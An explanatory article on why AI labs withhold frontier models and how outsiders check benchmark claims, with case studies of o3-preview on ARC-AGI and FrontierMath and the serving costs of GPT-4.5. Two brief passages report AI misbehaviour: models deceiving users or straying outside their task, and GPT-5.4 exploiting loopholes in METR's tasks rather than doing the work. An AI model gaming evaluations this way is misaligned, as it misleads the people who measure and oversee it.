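# Why AI labs withhold or delay their strongest models, and how benchmark scores are checked when outsiders cannot run the model

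## What counts as a release, a benchmark score and a check

AI companies usually introduce a new model with a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 software bugs to repair or 198 multiple-choice science questions, used to compare models. Customers can often try the new model the same day, so anyone who doubts a score can rerun the test. But between December 2024 and late 2026, several frontier labs (companies that train models among the most capable of the day) published scores for models that were unavailable to the public or too expensive for most testers. Readers had to decide how far to believe those scores, and often had to guess why the lab was holding the model back.

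### Stages of release

Every model starts in internal use, when only the lab's staff can run it and outsiders may not know it exists. The lab may then give access to testers, usually outside organisations that look for dangers or measure abilities under a confidentiality agreement. In a limited preview, chosen partners or customers use the model for real work. General availability means any paying customer can use it through an app or an API, which lets other people's software send the model many requests automatically. Some labs go further and publish the weights, the file of numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without asking the lab.

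*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out a similar scale with six levels, from fully closed to fully open. It puts chat websites and APIs on different levels because a website that only takes typed questions limits outside research. The difference matters for benchmarks, which can require thousands of requests. Ordinary computers cannot run the largest models even when labs offer them for download. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that access depends on people's resources and skill as well as on the lab's release decision.

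The best-known early case of a withheld language model is GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a version with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) in *Better language models and their implications* and reported record scores for it on several language benchmarks. It published only a version with 117 million parameters, citing the danger that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. Outsiders therefore could not reproduce the record scores. In May, OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security research. It called this procedure "staged release", in which a developer releases a family of models in steps and people study the effects of each step before the next. OpenAI released the full model nine months after the announcement. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and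 a survey by its partners at Cornell University had found that readers rated the full model's text barely more credible than that of the next size down (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale). Solaiman reviewed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that closed or limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2.

Misuse was the stated reason in 2019 and remains a common one, since a model with strong hacking skills, for example, could help criminals. Labs may also have other reasons. A very large model can cost more to run than customers will pay. The lab may lack the chips to serve millions of people, even if every request would earn a profit. The model may behave unreliably, for example by deceiving its users or straying outside the task they set. A government may ask the lab to wait. The model may be too small an improvement over the one already on sale to justify a launch.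 The lab may also want to keep its best model away from rivals, who can train their own models on a public model's answers, a practice called distillation. Several of these motives can apply at once, and the lab need announce only one. Different motives can also lead to the same restriction. For example, a lab may limit access to a short list of approved customers because it is short of chips or because it is worried about hackers.

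### What a score belongs to

A benchmark score depends on the whole test setup, and the model's name specifies very little of that setup. A lab saves many versions of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints of the same model can score differently. The score also depends on the harness, which is the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries, and on the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model computes before it answers. The tester also decides how many attempts to allow, who or what grades the answers, and whether to run all of the benchmark's tasks or only some. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to state most of these details, along with the safeguards that were active and the budget in time, money and text.

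Two testers can report different scores for the same model because they use different methods, as an invented example shows. Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming tasks. A model solves 50 of them every time, solves another 16 on about half of its attempts, and never solves the remaining 34. The lab leaves out 4 of those 34 because it cannot get them to run on its machines. It gives the model three attempts at each of the other 96 tasks and counts a task as solved if any attempt passes. The chance that all three attempts at an uncertain task fail is about 1/8, so the model solves about 14 of the 16, as well as the 50 it always solves. The lab reports 64 out of 96, or 67%. An outside tester gets all 100 tasks to run, allows one attempt at each, and finds that the model solves the same 50 and 8 of the uncertain ones, or 58%. Both used the same checkpoint, harness and grader, and neither has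 misled anyone as long as both state their methods.

A lab could truthfully report different scores from the same test, depending on how it counts repeated attempts. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, allowed three attempts per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one of the three attempts on 75.1% of tasks, and all three on 48.8%.

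The harness matters about as much. *ShellBench* ran 18 models in five harnesses each, and a typical model's scores in its best and worst harnesses differed by 8.3 percentage points. The gap between the strongest and weakest models in the same harness was much larger, typically about 48 points. But the average scores of the three leading models were only 1.1 points apart, so a reader comparing them first needs to know which harness was used. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a coding tool sold by the model's developer, Anthropic.

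Token budgets and grading can change a result even more. In one set of hacking exercises that OpenAI cites, the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit on each run from 10 million to 100 million tokens. (A token is about three quarters of an English word, and labs measure and price model use in tokens.) Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI also cites a measurement of GPT-5.4 by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The first estimate was about 13 hours. It fell to about 6 after people reviewed the successes and rejected those in which the model had exploited a loophole instead of doing the work.

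Scores on simple quizzes vary less. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of new models, varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone can produce with so few questions. The large swings come mostly from tests in which a model works through many steps with tools, and labs increasingly rely on these tests. Scores on such tests may also leave out some tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified for two of its models, because of trouble with the test setup.

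Some of this variation is deliberate. A lab that builds the best harness it can for its own model is measuring how much the model can do, while a tester who runs every model in one plain harness is measuring which model does better under equal conditions. OpenAI advises evaluators to say which kind of claim their setup supports. Readers go wrong when they compare a score from one kind of test with a score from the other.

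### Why scores from different labs rarely line up

Comparing two models requires at least that both were tested on the same benchmark, and often they were not. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Its dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were highlighted by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

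When only one developer reports a score on a benchmark, readers have nothing to compare it with and cannot tell whether, say, 70% is remarkable or ordinary. If the model is on sale, outside testers can run it on the benchmarks that competitors use. They need the lab's consent to do this with a withheld model, and the lab decides which results to publish. Developers sometimes create the benchmarks too. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer created, alone or with others, and then used to report its own model's score.

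The study's headline figure is based on launch announcements and excludes model cards, the more technical documents that accompany many releases. It therefore reflects what developers advertise, and their model cards may have more benchmarks in common. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a later count, included model cards but covered only programming. It found 26 different public coding benchmarks across 39 releases by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026.

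Labs that report the same benchmark seldom describe their setups well enough for anyone to compare them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Developers documented their tests worse than outsiders did.

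### Kinds of check, from weakest to strongest

A reader may doubt anything about a score from the arithmetic to which model produced it, and some checks settle more of these doubts than others. The checks below are in order of how much a reader must still take on trust.

1. The lab's own report. Here the reader trusts the lab for everything. That trust is often deserved: Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. But GPQA consists of fixed questions with one right letter each, and a developer has far more room for choice in a test of agents.

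2. Regrading of published answers. The lab publishes what the model wrote, and outsiders mark it again. They can catch a faulty grader or a wrong answer key without ever touching the model. They cannot tell from the answers how many attempts the lab made, how much computing it spent, or whether it threw away a worse run.

3. An outside run at the lab's invitation. The tester now sends the tasks and records the answers, so the lab can no longer pick the best of several runs. It still picks the tester, the date and the checkpoint. And if the tasks are public, the model may have met them in training, a problem known as contamination.

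4. An outside run on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that the tester keeps from the lab. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, tests frontier models in this way, sometimes before release. Under the rules in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, labs must agree to retain none of the data. The foundation still calls the tasks "semi-private", because they pass through the labs' servers and some may leak over time. It watches for leaks by comparing scores on these tasks with scores on public ones. Two of its rules matter for withheld models. It spends at most $10,000 on a run, which shuts out the most expensive setups. And it publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the public release, but sets no deadline for a model that never comes out. Held-out tasks also do nothing to prove that the checkpoint under test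 is the one that customers will later get.

5. Free repetition by anyone. Once a model is generally available or its weights are public, a sceptic can test the version that people actually use, with any harness and any tasks, and needs nobody's permission (though the bill may be large). A stranger who reruns only the public tasks can miss contamination that a held-out set would reveal, so the strongest evidence comes from open access and fresh tasks together.

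Rerunning a benchmark does not always reproduce the score exactly, even when everyone acts in good faith. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes local reruns of three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of tests with official records. On one benchmark of factual questions, the new and official marks agreed for about 92% of the items, and random variation in the models' answers could explain the difference. Some other mismatches arose because software had reordered the rows of data. For models that testers reach over the internet, Epoch AI found that the biggest source of error was the company serving the model. Some providers cut answers short, returned blanks or ignored the setting for reasoning effort, and these problems were worst with new models. A poor result in the first days after a launch may therefore be the service's fault, and a tester has to rule that out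 before accusing the lab of inflating its score.

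## OpenAI's o3: record scores from a version that was never sold

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model that works through a long chain of written steps before it answers. It was not yet for sale. OpenAI said o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which other models had solved less than 2%. The ARC Prize Foundation joined the broadcast to report that o3 had set a record on its puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. The model that OpenAI released as o3 on April 16, 2025 was different from the one tested in December, and it scored far lower on both benchmarks.

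### The December test on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and may submit two answers. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should help very little. People do well on the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who took the private version scored 97% and 98%. Language models did badly for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to the ARC Prize foundation's account of the o3 test, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

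The foundation tested an early version of o3, now known as o3-preview, on 100 semi-private tasks and 400 public ones. At OpenAI's direction, it ran each set twice, once with 6 samples per task and once with 1,024. A sample is one complete attempt by the model to reason to an answer. With 6 samples, o3-preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks and 82.8% on the public ones. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% and 91.5%.

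The benchmark accepts only two answers, so the 1,024 samples in the second setting had to be reduced to a final answer. OpenAI has not explained how o3-preview did this. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from about June 2025, mentions the sample setting as an example of a general technique in which the model is run many times and the answer is chosen by vote. The technique works, but with steeply falling returns. About 170 times as many samples cut the failures on the semi-private tasks roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%, while the average time per task rose from 1.3 minutes to 13.8.

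OpenAI also told the foundation that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of 400 puzzles. This was within the rules. The training puzzles are meant to teach solvers the format and the basic ideas used in the test, such as objects and counting, and they are separate from the test tasks. (In April 2025 ARC Prize used looser wording than in December, 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could be taken to include test tasks.) But training on these puzzles makes the jump from GPT-4o's 5% hard to interpret. Some of it came from better reasoning, and some may have come from familiarity with this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize said at the time that it had not tested a version without the training, so it could not separate the two.

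The semi-private tasks offer a partial check on whether o3-preview had memorised the public ones, because a model that had done so should score much lower on the semi-private set. o3-preview scored 7 points lower there with 6 samples and 4 points lower with 1,024, but with only 100 semi-private tasks, chance could easily produce gaps of that size. Chollet and colleagues later described a problem that this comparison would miss. If the public and private puzzles are similar enough, a model can gain from practising on the public ones without having seen any of the private ones. As evidence they cite a later Google model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning (3 stands for green, for example) although the prompt used only numbers and never mentioned colours. They think this familiarity helps models on the test, but say they cannot measure by how much.

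Specialised programs had also made progress by then. ARC Prize noted in the same report that a large ensemble of low-compute programs from its public competition could reach 81% on the private test. o3-preview stood out because it was a general-purpose model, and earlier general-purpose models had barely scored at all. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but added that o3 still failed some very easy tasks.

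### One run, three prices

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize estimated the cost of each run by multiplying the number of tokens used by another model's price per token. It has since changed which model's price it uses twice, and each change altered the estimated cost of the same run.

In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison (2024) recorded the first version of the table on the day it came out. That version listed the public run with 6 samples at $6,677. The run used 111 million tokens, so the price was about $60 per million. ARC Prize did not give a cost for the runs with 1,024 samples, but noted that they used roughly 172 times as much compute. At the same price per token, the 5.7 billion tokens in the larger semi-private run would cost $342,000, or $3,420 for each of the 100 tasks. Press reports rounded this to about $3,000.

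In March 2025 ARC Prize began estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* quotes Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, who called o1-pro "a closer comparison of true o3 cost" because of the amount of computing involved. The new price was about ten times the old one. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, put the new estimate at close to $30,000 a task, though multiplying the number of tokens by the price gives $34,200. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro, a later and more expensive variant of the released model. This lowered the estimate for the same task to $4,560.

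The table below works out all four runs at each price, next to the cost that ARC Prize now publishes.

| Run | Tokens | At $60 per million | At $600 per million | At $80 per million | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 6 samples | 33.5 million | $2,010 | $20,100 | $2,680 | $2,680 |
| Semi-private, 1,024 samples | 5.7 billion | $342,000 | $3,420,000 | $456,000 | $456,000 |
| Public, 6 samples | 111 million | $6,660 | $66,600 | $8,880 | $66,772 |
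| Public, 1,024 samples | 9.5 billion | $570,000 | $5,700,000 | $760,000 | $760,000 |

Three of the published costs match the $80 price exactly, but the third row's $66,772 is ten times the original $6,677. ARC Prize seems to have left this row at the o1-pro price by mistake in the last update. At $80 the run would cost $8,880, or about $22 a task instead of the published $167. As the table stands, a public task appears to cost six times as much as a semi-private one at the same setting, although it used fewer tokens.

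The token counts also differ unexpectedly between the two task sets. On the semi-private tasks, the larger run used 170 times as many tokens as the smaller one, which fits the ratio of 1,024 samples to 6, and each sample took about 56,000 tokens in both runs. On the public tasks, the larger run used only 86 times as many, and tokens per sample fell from about 46,000 in the smaller run to about 23,000 in the larger. ARC Prize does not explain this difference, which affects cost estimates based on the 172-fold note. Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 to get a rough estimate of $1.15 million for the larger public run, but using the token count instead, at the same price per token, would give half that.

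These figures estimate what a customer would have paid for a model that no customer could buy. They don't show what OpenAI spent, since a price per token includes whatever margin the seller chooses. At all three prices, the 87.5% score would have cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle to solve them. The cost of the cheaper setting is less certain. The estimate was about $20 a task at first, then $200 at o1-pro prices, and is now $27. At $200 a task, the run would have exceeded the foundation's own $10,000 limit. The June 2025 comparison with later models still lists $200, which makes o3-preview look more than seven times as expensive as it does on the foundation's December page.

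### The o3 that customers got

ARC Prize tested the released o3 within days and published the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* on April 22, 2025. The model scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. It did not score above 3% at either setting on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that ARC Prize had launched the month before.

OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released o3 was not the model from December. The released model could take in images, while the preview handled only text. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products. It had not trained the model directly on ARC-AGI, though its training data probably included some of the puzzles, because they are on the public internet. Customers also could not get as much computing per answer as the preview had used. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff,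 explained some of these changes in a livestream that BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes. Zhou said that the company had made the model cheaper and faster to run, and that "you won't have to wait as long when you're asking for an answer".

By June, ARC Prize also had a complete result at high effort, 60.8% at about $0.50 a task. That was 15 points below the score from the cheaper preview run and 27 points below the score from the more expensive one. The o3-pro variant, also at high effort, did not close the gap, scoring 59.3% at a cost of $4.16 a task.

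Although the preview used a lot of computing, the evidence does not show that the reduction in computing caused the whole drop. OpenAI changed the model, the training on ARC puzzles and the computing per answer between the two tests. Separating these causes would require running the preview with one sample per task, or running a preview without the ARC training, and only OpenAI could arrange either.

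### Sixty-three missing answers

The complete high-effort result took until June because the first attempt, in April, had failed. In that attempt, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 semi-private tasks and got 82% of those 37 right. ARC Prize warned readers not to use the 82% figure, which looks better than the preview's 75.7% and came at a fraction of the price.

The 82% score covers only the 37 tasks o3 answered, about 30 of them correctly. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 30%, if it would have failed all 63 missing tasks, to 93%, if it would have solved them all. The medium-effort run was missing only 7 answers, so its score must lie between 53% and 60%. ARC Prize counted those missing answers as wrong and published 53%.

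The 37 missing tasks were not a random selection, so the range can't reasonably be narrowed by assuming that o3 would have done about as well on them as on the others. o3 takes longer on harder puzzles. ARC Prize's software held a connection open while it waited for each answer, and the connection tended to time out during long waits, so the hard puzzles were the most likely to go missing. ARC Prize found two signs of this in its data. Among the answers that arrived, the early ones were right more often than the late ones. The tasks that went missing at high effort were also ones that models at lower effort tended to fail.

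The later result suggests how large the error was. If o3 scored 60.8% on all 100 tasks and would again have solved 30 of the first 37, it solved only about 31 of the other 63, or 49%. The smaller model o4-mini showed the same pattern at high effort, with 89% accuracy on the 29 tasks it first answered and 58.7% on the full set.

This kind of bias can affect any test of a slow model in which some answers never arrive. Readers can guard against it by checking the number of tasks attempted as well as the percentage correct. The score is probably too high if the tester dropped the unanswered tasks from the total, and probably too low if the tester counted them as failures.

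### What the preview scores were good for

As evidence that this kind of system could solve the puzzles, the December result holds up fairly well. The foundation ran the test itself, on tasks it had kept back. It published the number of samples, the tokens and the training on ARC puzzles alongside the scores, and released the data from the high-compute runs so that others could look at what the model got wrong. Doubts remain about how much the ARC training helped. But even a sceptic who took 15 points off the cheaper score for it would be left with about 60%, against 5% for GPT-4o. Later models have far surpassed all of these scores: the best result on ARC-AGI-1 now stands at 99%, according to Epoch AI's *o3-pro* page. (Those scores may owe something to familiarity too, for the reason that Chollet and colleagues give.)

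The same result was a poor guide to the product. A company that planned in January 2025 around a model that solves three quarters of these puzzles would have received one that solved about half, or three fifths at the highest setting. It could not have predicted the drop from the December figures, although the price should have made it suspicious. A lab can raise a score by running the model longer and more often, and has no obligation to sell the model at that setting. ARC Prize, which wrote in June that "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science," concluded that a score should be reported with its cost.

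### FrontierMath: 25% in December, 10% in April

OpenAI gave much less information about its other record, which was on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. The model writes a short program that returns its answer, so a computer can mark it. In the December broadcast, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said that o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings" got over 25%. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers. OpenAI had run the test itself, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page confirms that Epoch took no part.

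On April 18, 2025, two days after the release, Epoch published its own result for the o3 that customers could use, a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch offered three possible reasons for the gap between this score and OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, it may have allowed more computing, and it had tested on a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch used a later one with 290.

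The change of problems cannot account for the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 solved. In the most favourable case, where the 290 include all of the earlier 180 and all 29 solved problems were among them, the score on the older set would be 29 out of 180, or 16%, still well short of 25%.

A difference in computing power is a more likely explanation. Epoch now limits a model to a million tokens per problem. It says it raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it, so the earlier limit was about 100,000. OpenAI has not said how many tokens its model used to score 25%, but on ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview used 57 million tokens per puzzle at the "aggressive" end of its range.

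Results for o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI did sell, suggest that the harness can also affect scores a great deal. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when it could use a Python tool, but the model scored 11% in Epoch's own harness. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives both figures. Because a threefold gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's results had already appeared with a model on the market, the gap for o3 is weak evidence that OpenAI had made the released model worse at mathematics.

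BusinessGhana also reported that OpenAI's December results included a second, lower score for o3, which roughly matched what Epoch found in April. If the preview already scored near 10% at ordinary settings, most of the difference came from the settings. The lower score was therefore a fair forecast of the product's score, but Chen had talked about the higher one.

Both figures also come from a flawed test. In June 2026 Epoch finished an audit of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models scored higher across the board on the corrected version and kept similar rankings. The 25% and the 10% therefore probably both understate ability. Finding out what o3-preview would have scored on the corrected problems would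 take a new run.

### OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems

A month after the December broadcast, a dispute broke out over OpenAI's funding of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the arrangement. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch and owns them. It has the problems and solutions for all but 50, for which it was to receive only the problems. Epoch may test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

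Hardly anyone outside the two organisations had known. The first public sign was a line in a new version of the FrontierMath paper, released on the day of the o3 announcement, that thanked OpenAI but did not mention ownership or access. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to it in January 2025 and complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. By January 21, Fortune (2025) was calling the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

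Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post and admitted a mistake. The contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI or disclosing its access until around the launch of o3. Epoch could have told all the mathematicians that an AI company was involved, but it told only some of them. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

Several people in the discussion found this promise too narrow, because a lab can gain from a benchmark without training on it. A lab that can run the test whenever it likes can try many small changes to a model and keep those that raise the score. The test then partly shapes the final model, even though the model never saw the problems in training. Rivals could not do this because they had no access to the test, yet OpenAI compared its score with theirs, which were under 2%. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that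 even a written promise would help, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it.

In OpenAI's defense, Besiroglu pointed out that its employees had publicly called FrontierMath a "strongly held out" test, and argued that labs benefit from having a test their models haven't been trained on. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that the 25% score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie. But he also wrote that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch was still developing that set, so the safeguard Besiroglu had cited was not ready when OpenAI announced its result.

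Later evidence bears on the suspicion indirectly. Epoch added a group of especially hard problems called Tier 4, again with OpenAI's money. OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch keeps the other 20 to itself. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's later model GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once across two runs. Five were among the 20 problems OpenAI had not seen (25%), and three were among the 28 it had (11%). The numbers are too small to draw much from the difference, but if access had been raising OpenAI's scores, one would expect the model to do better on the problems OpenAI had seen. The result does not carry over to o3-preview, a different model tested on different problems. Epoch could not settle that case with its April 2025 test either, because the only o3 it could run was the one on sale.

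## GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth: how serving cost shapes a release

OpenAI could make o3 cheaper by letting it compute less for each answer. This helps much less when a model's cost comes from its size, because a very large model is expensive to run even for a one-sentence answer. OpenAI and Meta each announced such a model in early 2025. OpenAI put GPT-4.5 on sale at 15 to 30 times the price of its standard model, and less than seven weeks later it announced that developers would lose access. Meta published scores for Llama 4 Behemoth while still training it, and never released it.

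### Why a larger model costs more to run

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them, and the reading usually takes longer. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that they fill 140 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 GB and can read at most 3,350 GB a second, so a server with eight H100s needs at least 5.2 milliseconds to read the weights once. If only one person is using the model, each read produces one token.

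Companies spread this cost by batching, which means running many people's requests in step so that each weight, once fetched, serves all of them. Extra requests cost almost nothing at first, because the arithmetic units would otherwise sit idle. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the batch size at which the arithmetic starts to take as long as the reading:

b* = (p × C) / (2 × B)

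Here p is the number of bytes per weight, C is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and B is the number of bytes it can read per second. The 2 stands for the multiplication and the addition that each weight requires. For an H100 and two-byte weights, b* is about 295 requests. In this simple model, batches larger than b* slow every request without lowering the cost per token.

Long contexts make batching harder. The server stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a request in a key-value cache, and rereads the whole cache each time it adds a token. Requests can share the weights, but each generally needs its own cache. For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes 42 GB for a request of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the cache can rival or exceed the weights in size at such lengths. *SLIM*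 (2026) explains that memory then limits the batch, because every active request holds a cache that keeps growing. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, and the weights leave 500 GB of it free, enough for only eleven requests of 128,000 tokens.

The table below gives rough costs for this server, based on Singh's figures for the model and chips and Erdil's assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. The estimates leave out the time chips spend exchanging data, so real costs would be higher.

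| Requests at once | Context of each | Data read per step | Tokens per second, all requests | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 tokens | 140 GB | 191 | $23 |
| 295 | 1,000 tokens | 237 GB | 33,400 | $0.13 |
| 11 | 128,000 tokens | 601 GB | 490 | $9 |

The last column is the hourly cost of the machines divided by the number of tokens they produce in an hour. Suppose a much larger model needs 64 chips at $3 an hour each and produces 4,000 tokens a second. In an hour, the chips cost $192 and produce 14.4 million tokens, so a million tokens cost about $13. If weak demand cuts output to 400 tokens a second, the cost per million rises to about $133. A large model's cost per token can stay high because a high price drives away the customers whose requests would have filled the batches.

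Erdil's full model, which includes the time chips spend exchanging data, puts the cost of Llama 3 70B at $0.27 per million tokens and that of Llama 3.1 405B, which has almost six times as many weights, at $1.31. The larger model is also slower, at 61 tokens a second per user compared with 107. Adding chips increases speed only up to a point, because the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the best possible speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large can run at most about half as fast.

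Many recent models reduce the arithmetic with a design called a mixture of experts, which divides many of the weights into groups ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. Developers therefore quote two sizes, the total number of weights and the number active for one token. The active number can make a busy service look cheaper to run than it is, because different requests need different experts. If each token uses one of 16 experts at random, Erdil's formula for the share of experts read in one step is 1 − (15/16)^b, where b is the number of requests. With 64 requests, the server reads about 98% of the experts, and so almost the whole model, though this reading is still shared among the 64 requests. The server also has to keep every expert in memory, including those it isn't using.

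### Scarce chips

The calculation so far assumes that a lab can rent chips whenever it likes. In the short run, however, a lab has a fixed number of chips, and while they are serving one model they can't be used for other work. Economists call the value of the best alternative use the opportunity cost.

A profitable model can still be a poor use of chips. Suppose the lab in the illustration sells its large model at $30 per million tokens. It takes in $432 an hour from 64 chips that cost $192 an hour. But if the same chips could run a small model at 80,000 tokens a second, and the lab could sell all of that output at $2 per million, they would bring in $576 an hour. The lab would have to charge $40 per million for the large model to match that. It might also prefer to use the chips to train its next model. Outsiders can't easily tell when a profitable model is a poor use of chips, because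 they don't know what else the lab would do with them.

### Distillation: keeping a model as a teacher

A large model can be useful even if it has no customers, because a lab can use it to train a smaller one. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the next token in a passage. In distillation, the smaller model (the student) also learns from the probabilities that the larger one (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. If a passage reads "she poured the tea into the cup", the text shows only that "cup" came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show that "mug" would have been reasonable and "Tuesday" would not. The student therefore learns more from each sentence and can end up better than if it had trained on the text alone.

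The lab pays to run the teacher over the training text, and the cheaper student then answers all the customers' requests. Running the teacher this way is also more efficient than using it to answer customers, because the text already exists and the chips can process many tokens of a passage at once instead of rereading the weights for each new token. Singh notes that this work is limited by arithmetic rather than memory.

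The lab can then sell the student model. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark as a distilled version of GPT-5.3, built for Cerebras's fast chips, and calls it "dumber". A student may not match its teacher. A lab that publishes the teacher's scores next to the student's product is advertising performance that customers won't get.

### GPT-4.5: on sale, then withdrawn

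OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025 as a "research preview" and called it its largest model. The extra computing went mainly into pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Unlike o3, GPT-4.5 did not reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists the model's price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4o, then the company's standard model, cost $2.50 and $10, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025).

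OpenAI did not have enough chips to launch GPT-4.5 to all its paying subscribers at once. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* quotes the chief executive calling it "a giant, expensive model" and saying the company was "out of GPUs". Subscribers paying $200 a month got the model first, while those paying $20 had to wait for OpenAI to add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week. On launch day, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) also warned developers that the model might not stay in the API, citing the opportunity cost of serving it "as we balance supporting current capabilities with building future models."

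GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o overall. It correctly answered 62.5% of the factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, and human testers preferred its answers in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of question. But it scored 36.7% on the mathematics competition AIME 2024, where OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3%. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, argued in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) that pre-training was no longer the best use of computing power, because the reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4.5 on most problems.

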